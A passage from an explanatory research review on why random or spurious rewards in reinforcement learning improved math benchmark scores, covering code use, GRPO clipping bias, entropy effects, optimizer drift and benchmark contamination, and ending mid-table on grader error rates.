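| Code → words | 57 | 59.6% | 71.9% |
| Words → words | 33 | 45.5% | 93.9% |

The model solved 78 more problems than before, and 64 of that gain came from the 142 problems where it switched from words to code. Where it used code both times, its accuracy fell slightly. At this stage, random reward had mostly changed how often the model used code, and there is no sign that it had improved the code.

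The comparison doesn't prove that switching caused the improvement, since the groups depend on what the model happened to write in a single answer before and after training. Accuracy also rose sharply on the 33 problems that the model answered in words both times, so something besides code must have changed.

If the model had used code in every answer and remained 60.9% accurate with it, its overall score would have risen by only 11.5 points. This is about half of the 21.4 points it gained under random reward, so more frequent use of code probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

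### Encouraging and suppressing code

To test whether code reasoning caused the gains, Shao and colleagues changed how often models used it. In one experiment, they did no training and made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." The table shows each model's original use of code and how its MATH-500 score changed. OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B trained further on example instructions and answers.

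| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change from forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | n/a | n/a | +10.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | n/a | n/a | −1.2 |
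| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | n/a | −21.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | n/a | −28.6 |

A single sentence therefore gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 70% of the improvement it got from 300 steps of random reward. The results across models mostly fit the idea that code helps only models that are good at it. Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception, because it never used code on its own but improved from 3% to 13% when made to use it.

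The forced opening sentence probably did more than add code. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers, so adding code to the other 8% could hardly have lowered its score from 41.6% to 22.2%. The sentence may also have changed the kind of code the model wrote or how it stated its answer.

In a second experiment, the team trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the word "python" and 0 for all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers. The two Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while the other models improved little. Like the format reward, this reward is informative but doesn't depend on whether an answer is right.

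The team then tried to suppress code by adding a ban to other rewards, so a response earned 1 only if it met the original condition and didn't contain "python". For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ban's effect depended on which reward it was added to.

- **Format reward:** the gain disappeared, as expected if it had come from code.
- **Wrong-label reward:** the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. On the harder competition problems it was smaller but didn't disappear.
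- **Correct reward:** the model still improved, which fits its better solutions in words.

The wrong-label result is hard to explain if code was the main cause of every gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward also brought out other useful habits.

Banning code often helped models that were bad at it. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format and wrong-label rewards alone, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when the ban was added. The ban carried useful information for this model because its answers without code were nearly twice as accurate as those with code.

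The team reported no random-reward run in which only answers without code could be rewarded. Such a run would be hard to interpret, because the reward would then carry information about whether an answer used code. The evidence that code explains the random-reward gain therefore comes from the rise in code during training and from the experiments that encouraged code.

Shao and colleagues identified one other habit that training could easily change. The Qwen2.5-Math models tended to repeat themselves, though less often when they used code. A reward of 1 for any answer that didn't repeat the same string more than ten times raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models, but it did little for the other models and made some worse.

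## Does the training algorithm create a signal of its own?

Random reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score more consistently than chance drift alone probably would, so some researchers looked for a cause in the training algorithm, where the main candidate is clipping.

### How clipping works

PPO and GRPO collect a batch of responses and then make several updates with it. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. The algorithms measure the difference with a ratio for each token:

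ρ = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

Here π_old is the token's probability when the model wrote the response, and π_new is its probability now. If the response has advantage A, each of its tokens adds the smaller of two numbers to the objective:

ρ · A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2, which allows a change of 20% in either direction.

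When the fixed limit replaces the ratio, the token's gradient is zero because the limit doesn't depend on the weights. With a positive advantage, this happens once ρ exceeds 1.2, so training stops raising the probability of a token that is already 20% more likely than before. With a negative advantage, it happens once ρ falls below 0.8. Clipping never blocks an update that would move a token's probability back towards its old value.

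Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. An algorithm that makes only one update per batch therefore never clips. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch, each with a different eighth of the responses. Clipping could have an effect from the second update onwards, because learning from one response also changes the probabilities of tokens in the others.

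### The average gradient under clipping

Without clipping, the average gradient under random reward is zero because positive and negative advantages cancel. Shao and colleagues showed where clipping upsets this balance. Suppose a token's ratio has risen to 1.3. A positive advantage now gives no gradient, but a negative one still pushes the probability down, so the average gradient points down. If the ratio has fallen to 0.7, only positive advantages have an effect, and the average points up. The average gradient for a token is therefore:

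- μ · ∇ρ if ρ is below 1 − ε
- 0 if ρ is within the range
- −μ · ∇ρ if ρ is above 1 + ε

The factor μ is the probability of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of positive advantages. When a fair coin flip decides each reward and responses are sampled in groups of 16, μ is about 0.48.

A derivation shows that, under random reward, clipping produces a non-zero average gradient, which pulls each token's probability back into the permitted range around its old value. The formula doesn't distinguish between tokens that were likely to begin with and tokens that were unlikely.

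The derivation assumes that a response's reward is independent of how much its tokens' probabilities have already changed. This is reasonable when each update uses new responses from the batch. If several updates used the same response, its reward would have contributed to those changes, and the formula would need revision.

### From a pull to a preference for likely tokens

Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping favours tokens that were already likely. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 has a ceiling of 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can never pull it down, though it can pull it up if it falls too far. A token with a probability of 0.02 has a ceiling of 0.024, so clipping can pull it down after a rise of just over 0.004. They suggested that the model would gradually do more of what it already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B included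 writing code.

In June 2025 they called this a hypothesis and said other factors might contribute. By February 2026 the paper's abstract said more firmly that the clipping bias "can amplify high-prior behaviors" learned in pretraining.

The two examples don't establish the net direction of clipping's effect. The likely token's probability has to fall from 0.85 to 0.68, an unusually large change, before clipping affects it. The unlikely token's probability has a lower limit as well as an upper one, and clipping raises it if it drops below 0.016.

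The answer is clearer for a two-arm bandit whose policy picks one arm 85% of the time and the other 15%. The rare arm reaches its clipping ceiling at 18%, when the likely arm has fallen to 82%, and its floor at 12%, when the likely arm has risen to 88%. Under coin-flip reward, the logit between the arms is equally likely to move either way, but it reaches the ceiling after moving 0.22 and the floor only after moving 0.26. Clipping therefore opposes a drift away from the likely arm slightly sooner than a drift towards it, so on average the policy is pushed towards the likely arm. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the result depends on the whole distribution.

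### Training without clipping

To test the conjecture, Shao and colleagues removed clipping by deleting the rule from the code, enlarging each update to use the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to the size of one update. The last two methods left one update per batch, so every ratio stayed at 1.

With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's responses rose during training, and code became more common. Without clipping, token probability stayed roughly constant, and code did not become steadily more common over 650 steps. Across several seeds, random reward with clipping consistently improved MATH-500 scores, while none of the versions without clipping improved the average score.

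The two versions with one update per batch were stable, but they also made an eighth as many updates, so the model had less opportunity to change whether or not clipping matters. Removing clipping while keeping eight updates per batch is a cleaner comparison. Those runs varied widely, and some reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues didn't identify why, but suggested that noisy updates sometimes happen to reinforce useful habits.

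### Comparing four algorithms

Oertell and colleagues used random reward to check whether training algorithms follow the true gradient, which is zero. They compared two algorithms that clip, PPO and GRPO, with two that don't:

- **RLOO** is a version of REINFORCE. Each response's baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.
- **REBEL** compares two responses at a time and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference in their rewards.

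When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH dataset, RLOO and REBEL improved its performance with correct rewards and left it unchanged with random ones. With random rewards, PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably, but not in a consistent direction. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

In another experiment, on a bandit whose two arms were equally good on average, GRPO moved towards the arm that was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE showed no such tendency. This agrees with the 85:15 calculation and supports the conjecture that clipping favours likely choices. The language-model results support it less. If clipping steadily strengthened a useful habit, GRPO should have improved the model with most seeds, but different seeds gave opposite outcomes, which look more like noise.

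### The opposite result

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) repeated Shao and colleagues' random-reward experiment with nearly the same settings and found almost the reverse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 often rose without clipping and could fall with it.

They then tried stricter limits of 15% and 10%, with six runs for each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% accuracy whatever the limit. Stricter clipping tended to make the successful runs more alike.

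Clipping was also rare, affecting about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%, compared with up to 1% in usual GRPO training. Chen and colleagues concluded that clipping mainly keeps training stable. In one run without it, the score of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the model's gradients became extremely large and its score dropped sharply.

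### Can such a small effect matter?

Chen and colleagues also argued from theory that clipping gives no meaningful learning signal and is too weak to explain the gains. For their training settings, they calculated that the average size of a response's unclipped objective is at least 17 times the average size of the correction that clipping makes to it.

A constant bias adds up over many updates, while random updates partly cancel each other, so that conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone. After n updates, a constant push of size 1 adds up to n, while random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n. The two are equal after 289 updates, when √n = 17. The 300 training steps in the original experiment contained 2,400 updates, enough for the constant push to have moved the model nearly three times as far as the noise would.

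This calculation assumes that the correction from clipping has its maximum size, one seventeenth, and is the same in every update. The correction may be smaller and partly random. If its constant part were a tenth as large, it would need 28,900 updates to match the noise. The bound also applies to the value of the objective, whereas the weights move according to its gradient. For a token just above the clipping limit, clipping barely changes the value but removes the whole gradient. The bound therefore doesn't show whether clipping can cause the gains.

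### Clipping and entropy

Measurements of entropy suggest that the effects of clipping accumulate even though it is rare. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random reward, the model's entropy fell steadily with clipping, which affected about one token in a thousand, and rose without it. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that clipping is too weak to matter, though a change in entropy need not improve the model's answers.

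To explain the rise without clipping, they proved a theorem about a policy that makes a single choice. For a small step size η, the average change in entropy after one update is approximately

−c · Φ(π) · η²

where c is a positive constant that depends on the group size, and Φ depends on how unevenly the policy spreads its probability. For two arms with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) · ln(β / (1 − β))

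At 50:50, Φ is 1 and entropy can only fall, because it is already at its maximum. At 90:10, Φ is about −0.76 and entropy rises on average. The average change switches from a fall to a rise when the likelier arm's probability reaches 82.4%. Beyond that point, a random step towards certainty lowers entropy by less than an equal step away from it raises entropy.

The same threshold applies to the plain softmax update for two arms. The threshold depends only on how entropy curves as the logit changes, and under either update rule the logit is equally likely to move up or down.

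The team sampled 64 responses to each of 500 training questions and estimated Φ for each question to see which side of the threshold the language model was on. Φ was negative for 358 questions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy without clipping. The match is only loose because the theorem covers a single choice and a response contains many.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effects of the two clipping limits. Under random reward, the upper limit lowers entropy if the tokens above it are rarer than average, because clipping holds back rare tokens that have become more likely. The lower limit raises entropy if the tokens below it are rarer than average, because clipping supports rare tokens that have become less likely. The net change in entropy depends on which effect is stronger.

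These conditions don't hold for every possible policy. Park and colleagues traced them to the way pretrained language models usually give most of the probability to a few tokens. They also found that engineers can raise or lower entropy in ordinary training by adjusting the two limits separately.

The two teams disagree about whether lower entropy explains the gains. Park and colleagues found that entropy fell under random reward in many model families, and they treat improved scores as a predictable result. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems and found that its score fluctuated without much improvement, even though clipping lowered entropy. In some runs without clipping, the score improved while entropy rose. Lower entropy was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for improvement.

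### Why stronger models might gain more

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and the larger QwQ-32B both improved with random reward, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. *Checking the Checkers* therefore lists model strength as a rival explanation to clipping and contamination.

Chen and colleagues offered a simple model of this pattern. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt are correct. If the grader rewards exactly those, their rewards exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Under coin-flip reward, this total is zero on average. The correct responses therefore lose n(G − n)/G on average, and the variance of this loss is n(G − n)/(4G).

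In a group of 16 responses, the expected loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct. The team argued that a strong model loses less to random grading, trains more steadily and is more likely to improve. They also proved that, as a model gets stronger, a smaller share of the loss comes from groups in which rewarded incorrect responses outnumber unrewarded correct ones.

The model explains steadiness better than improvement. The formula gives the same loss of 1.75 when only 2 of the 16 responses are correct, so very weak language models should be steady too. More importantly, the loss is measured relative to correct grading. Even when it is small, correct responses still get an average advantage of zero, so nothing in the model makes them more likely.

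The same paper also suggests that greater certainty helps a model that is usually right and hurts one that is usually wrong. Clipping could still contribute by making the model more certain, which is close to what Shao and colleagues proposed. This wouldn't explain the runs that improved without clipping while entropy rose.

### What normalization changes

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a single rewarded response in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9 instead of 0.94. The division gives every group with mixed rewards an average squared advantage of 1, so a group with one rewarded response disturbs the model about as much as a group with eight.

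Dividing by the standard deviation makes the updates noisier but doesn't bias them, since each response still has an expected advantage of zero. So this alone can't explain why GRPO favored the more likely arm in the bandit experiment.

Rare rewards are harder to explain by clipping. When the chance of reward was 0.1%, only about one group per training step had mixed rewards and therefore affected the model. Clipping requires one update to move the policy and a later update in the same step to have non-zero advantages. Only about 27% of steps would contain two or more groups with mixed rewards, although the optimizer's momentum could also move the policy during a step. Clipping therefore had far fewer opportunities to act than with a fair coin, but the score eventually rose about as much.

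The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. A token in a 100-token response therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. When reward is random, this doesn't favour short or long responses on average, because the advantage is independent of length.

With a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, dividing by length would make training favour short responses, because each response would in effect receive a reward of 1 divided by its length. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's average reward, which makes every advantage zero.

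### Drift caused by Adam

The optimizer can also change entropy by changing the probabilities of tokens that the model never sampled. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect. Raising or lowering one token's probability moves the probabilities of all the others in the opposite direction. The update pushes each unsampled token in proportion to its own probability, which is tiny for most of the vocabulary.

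These pushes have little effect under plain gradient descent, but Adam's rescaling can turn them into steps of ordinary size. Decugis and colleagues calculated that all unsampled tokens then move by about the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of the summed advantages. A negative sum makes rare tokens more probable and raises entropy, while a positive sum lowers entropy.

They tested this with informative rewards by changing the weight of failed responses. Giving failures more weight raised entropy, and giving successes more weight lowered it. Like Chen and colleagues, they found that entropy was a poor guide to how well a model was learning.

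In GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so their effects on unsampled tokens roughly cancel. In REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 and no baseline, every advantage is positive, so under Adam each update would lower the probabilities of unsampled tokens. This may be one reason a constant reward can make a model more certain, as it did in the translation experiments.

Clipping and length normalization could upset GRPO's balance, since clipping removes some pushes and length normalization changes their relative size. Adam might then enlarge a small imbalance. If so, the size of the clipping correction before Adam rescales it would poorly indicate its effect on the model. The experiments by Decugis and colleagues don't show how large this effect would be under coin-flip reward.

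### Differences between the experiments

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in set-up. Chen and colleagues used the same training problems, learning rate and batch size as Shao and colleagues. By their account, Oertell and colleagues used different problems, limited responses to 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and set the learning rate to a fifth of the original.

Random drift is proportional to the learning rate and to the square root of the number of updates, so at a fifth of the learning rate, a model needs about 25 times as many updates to drift equally far. The low rate could help explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed level, although PPO and GRPO still changed the model.

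The prompts may also have differed. Chen and colleagues say that Shao and colleagues left out Qwen's usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, but Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's default prompt, which includes that instruction. This model is very sensitive to whether the instruction is included.

Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. If every run had a 50% chance of improving, at least five out of six runs would improve about 11% of the time, and at most one would improve another 11% of the time. Two teams that each ran six seeds with the same settings could therefore reach opposite conclusions about clipping.

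## Did random reward improve reasoning, or recall and test format?

Even a repeatable rise in MATH-500 scores wouldn't show that a model reasons better. After training on random reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have recalled more test problems from pretraining, learned the test's answer format, or made better use of mathematical skill it already had. More than one of these could be true.

### Completing unfinished problems

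A model that has seen a problem many times may finish it from its opening words. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, first posted in July 2025, uses this to test for contamination. The team gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and let them continue, always choosing the most likely token. The team then recorded how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly and how often it contained the correct answer.

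One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n > 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors, from the same words.

The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly. LiveMathBench is a newer test, in a version from May 2025.

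| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Some exact matches are probably guesses, since the last fifth of a problem may be a stock phrase. When only 60% of the problem is shown, guessing rarely works, and neither model completed any problem from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The 54.6% rate on MATH-500 is therefore strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen much of that test.

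When given only 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model wrote a continuation containing the correct answer 53.6% of the time. Shao and colleagues recorded a lower score, 49.4%, for the same model with the complete problems. The two scores come from different prompts and marking rules, but they suggest that the model could recall many answers before any reinforcement learning, and that the original test set-up kept it from doing so.

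### Freshly generated arithmetic

If random reward works by bringing out recalled answers, it shouldn't help with problems that nobody had written before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this with a program that builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions, tested the model on another 300, and repeated the experiment with ten-step expressions.

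The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost always have been 0. The team therefore replaced the usual correct-answer reward with one that gives partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,586.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 8,596 earns about 0.5.

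With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed the untrained model's best result in 16 attempts per problem. With coin-flip reward, training was unstable. The model made small gains on five-step problems, which the team attributed to learning the answer format, but these mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding the model for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. The team concluded that mathematical strength couldn't explain the MATH-500 gains, because if it did, an equally strong model should have gained here too.

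That conclusion goes too far, because the arithmetic is not only newer than MATH-500 but also tests a different skill. A typical competition problem requires the model to find a method, while these expressions require it to carry long decimals through several operations without a calculator. Training might improve the choice of method, for instance by making the model write solutions as code, without improving this kind of arithmetic. Random reward did little on AIME 2025, which is more similar to MATH-500, but its problems are also much harder.

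### Tracing recall through the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They began with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ))

where P(yₜ) is the probability the model gives to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If the model is certain of every token, it is 1.

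Yan and colleagues measured perplexity after 0, 50, 100 and 150 steps of training on reward for wrong answers. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity on the correct answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text, including the problem, rose. Both rose for Llama and OLMo models, and Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high. The researchers concluded that training had strengthened a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

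The rise on full text is not very surprising, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses and does nothing to keep its predictions of the problem's wording accurate. The fall on answers is better evidence of recall. The formula scores an answer directly after the prompt, with no working in between, so recall explains the fall more naturally than better calculation does.

Next, they compared "leaked" questions, which the model got right only after training, with "stable" questions, which it got right both before and after. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. When they copied the trained model's internal activity into the untrained model, copying MLP activity restored much more of the trained model's accuracy than copying attention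 activity. The effect stayed strong up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the signal.

They then put the original MLP weights back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, and on leaked MinervaMath questions from 88% to 72%. Accuracy on stable questions hardly changed. The untrained model scored 78% and 50% on the two leaked sets, so restoring these layers removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath.

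They could also raise or lower accuracy without changing any weights. Strengthening ten neurons in layer 18 raised accuracy on the two tests by 4.4 points, and weakening them lowered it by 3.8, while LiveMathBench showed no consistent effect. They also tried weakening 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector found signs of leakage in the prompt. The detector found such signs for 79 of 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers, and weakening the neurons made 19 of those 79 wrong. It found none on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

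These experiments support a role for recall, but they don't show how large it is. The other 109 newly correct answers survived the selective test. A question also counted as leaked if the model began to get it right for any reason. The label is noisy, since the untrained model solved 78% of the MATH-500 questions it had supposedly got wrong. The independent evidence that MinervaMath was contaminated is weak. Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed only one of the benchmark's 272 problems when given the first 60% of each. However, Yan and colleagues found that the model's completions of newly solved questions moved closer to the original wording after training.

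The results are also weaker evidence about random reward than about spurious reward in general, and random reward may work differently. The perplexity measurements and the comparisons with other model families used models trained on reward for wrong answers, and that reward carries information. The layer experiments used a model trained on "spurious" reward, which in this paper covers random, format and wrong-answer rewards.

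The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench whether it was rewarded for correct answers, for wrong answers or at random, and largely on the same questions each time. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better answer format and existing ability, because they found no sign of recall on that test.

### A starting score that may have been too low

A chat template is fixed text that surrounds a user's message and marks where the model's reply should begin. Assistant models are trained with such templates, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, which has only been pretrained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official template lowered its MATH-500 score considerably. Training on random reward raised the score to about what the model had reached without the template before that training. Much of the apparent gain could therefore have come from the model adapting to the template.

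This fits the finding that the model could answer many unfinished problems when it had no template. Recall and format may both have contributed, with training teaching the model to put answers it could already recall into a form the grading program could read.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a broader criticism of seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They found that most of the papers reported scores for the models before this training that were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in a separate standardised evaluation. They listed possible causes, including the prompt, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length and how answers were extracted. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they used a starting score of 64.3% instead of 49.4%. The higher score came from the standardised evaluation, which gave the model no worked examples.

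The table applies that starting score to the gains in the first version of the paper by Shao and colleagues.

| Reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 points | 78.2% | 13.9 points |
| Wrong label | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Format | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |

Format reward now adds almost nothing, as one would expect if the untrained model's main problem in the original test had been format.

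However, the last column compares scores from two different test set-ups. If the better set-up also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the original gains would be correct. Checking this requires testing the models in the same way before and after training. Chandak and colleagues could not do so because the trained weights weren't available, and they asked researchers to publish weights and individual answers in future.

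Their criticism has support beyond the recalculated gains. If better prompts and settings take the untrained model to 64.3%, it could have gained about 15 of the 21.4 points under random reward without any training. The experiment that forced the model to begin its answers with a sentence about Python raised the score to 64.4%, which supports this. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly reports that, across the field, gains can shrink when researchers match the number of attempts and use decontaminated tests.

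### Gains on problems with no sign of a leak

In their summary for ICML, Shao and colleagues wrote that making code more common can raise scores without teaching the model new reasoning skills. If random reward brings out existing skill in this way, it should also raise scores on uncontaminated problems, provided the model is already good at them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this prediction. They measured how well a model suits a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

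1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 16 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@4 is about 45%. A high pass@k shows that the model can find the answer, even if it often fails on a single attempt.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on a separate collection of logic puzzles for the logic tests. Both models had a high pass@k on Operation, a set of puzzles designed to require little outside knowledge. Neither could reproduce the rest of any of these puzzles word for word, even when given 80% of the text. The team classed both models as weak on BBH, a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

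| Test and model | Before | Random | Format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, Qwen | 27.2% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| Operation, Llama | 60.4% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| BBH, Qwen | 45.2% | 32.7% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| BBH, Llama | 38.6% | 32.1% | 36.4% | 49.1% |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 40.8% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 71.0% |
| MATH-500, Llama | 32.5% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 38.6% |

Random reward helped both models on Operation and hurt both on BBH. Wu and colleagues concluded that spurious rewards can work without contamination when a model is already good at the task.

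Format may also explain some of these gains. On Operation, format reward helped Llama almost as much as random reward did. Format alone is a less likely explanation for Qwen, which gained 26.4 points from random reward and only 10.0 from format reward. The link with existing skill also has exceptions. Random reward raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the team had classed it as weak. The MATH-500 gain for Qwen2.5-7B conflicts with the original study, in which random reward was the only reward that didn't clearly help this model.

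A model that can't complete a puzzle word for word may still have seen it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that a search of the Olmo 3 training data found many passages equivalent to test questions but worded differently. Ordinary filters miss this *soft contamination* because they look for matching strings of words. *Olmo 3* had used random reward to check for leaks and found no gains, so reworded copies may not be enough for random reward to improve scores.

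### Learning from meaningless questions

Newly generated problems avoid this uncertainty. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo-2 checkpoints on generated arithmetic word problems and sometimes got large gains from random reward. The checkpoint that gained most was taken soon after the start of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen data. Its accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four of those runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have gained little on average. Of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8.

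A model can therefore make a large gain from random reward without having seen leaked questions, so such a gain is not a reliable sign of contamination.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each math question in the training data with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the final number on a marked line. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

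The model couldn't have practised solving these training questions or recalled their answers, because there was nothing to solve. It could still have practised responding to the instruction, by reasoning in steps and ending with a number. This makes it more likely that training changed how the model used its existing ability than that it taught the model new mathematics. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be superficial, perhaps just a more reliable way of choosing words. They suggest measuring pass@k after training and checking whether the model answers reworded questions consistently.

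The starting model affected the gains even when the training data were identical. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored responses and coin-flip rewards. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one gained 4.5. With responses written by the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. A stronger model's advantage under random reward therefore can't come only from writing better responses to learn from.

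### Does the Llama result rule out contamination?

Chen and colleagues argued that contamination doesn't explain the gains. Their evidence was that the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved with random reward, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, gained less.

But their paper also states that the distilled model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The distilled model's gain shows that the effect isn't limited to the Qwen-Math family, but not that a model can gain without having seen the test. The direct evidence of contamination in the base, Llama3.1-8B, is modest. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 3.8% of the problems, far fewer than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It is harder to judge how much the distilled model picked up from its teacher.

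Later tests might not settle that question, because reinforcement learning can hide contamination. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on test material and then applied reinforcement learning. After 280 steps, a detector's score had fallen from 91% to nearly 50%, the score expected from guessing.

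The weaker Qwen result is also compatible with recall. It shows that possible contamination isn't enough for a large gain, but a smaller model may have memorised less. Yan and colleagues found a weaker leakage signal in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than in the seven-billion-parameter version. The generated problems that Mao and colleagues used are therefore better evidence than the comparison between Llama and Qwen that contamination isn't the complete explanation.

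*Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 review, does not settle whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains from random reward. It finds that the rival studies agree that a strong prior can produce gains where the reward's error rates predict none, and that tests older than the model "can make any reward look useful". Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the problem could affect much of the field. Like Shao and colleagues, the review recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as controls. It also recommends using problems newer than the model's training data.

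## How much information must a reward carry to steer training?

Most graders fall somewhere between perfect and random. A grading program may reject a correct answer written as a decimal because it accepts only fractions, and software tests may pass code that has a bug. Two error rates describe such a grader: the share of wrong answers it rewards and the share of correct answers it rejects.

### The J measure

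Subtracting both error rates from 1 gives J, which statisticians call Youden's index. It equals a correct answer's chance of reward minus a wrong answer's chance. If a grader rewards wrong answers with probability a, a policy that answers correctly with probability q has an expected reward of

a + J · q

When J is positive, more accurate policies earn more reward. When J is zero, accuracy doesn't affect reward, and when J is negative, the least accurate policy earns the most. *Checking the Checkers* lists the MATH-500 tests that produced the figures below for the two real graders.

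| Grader | Wrong answers it rewards | Correct answers it rejects | J |
|---|---|---|---|
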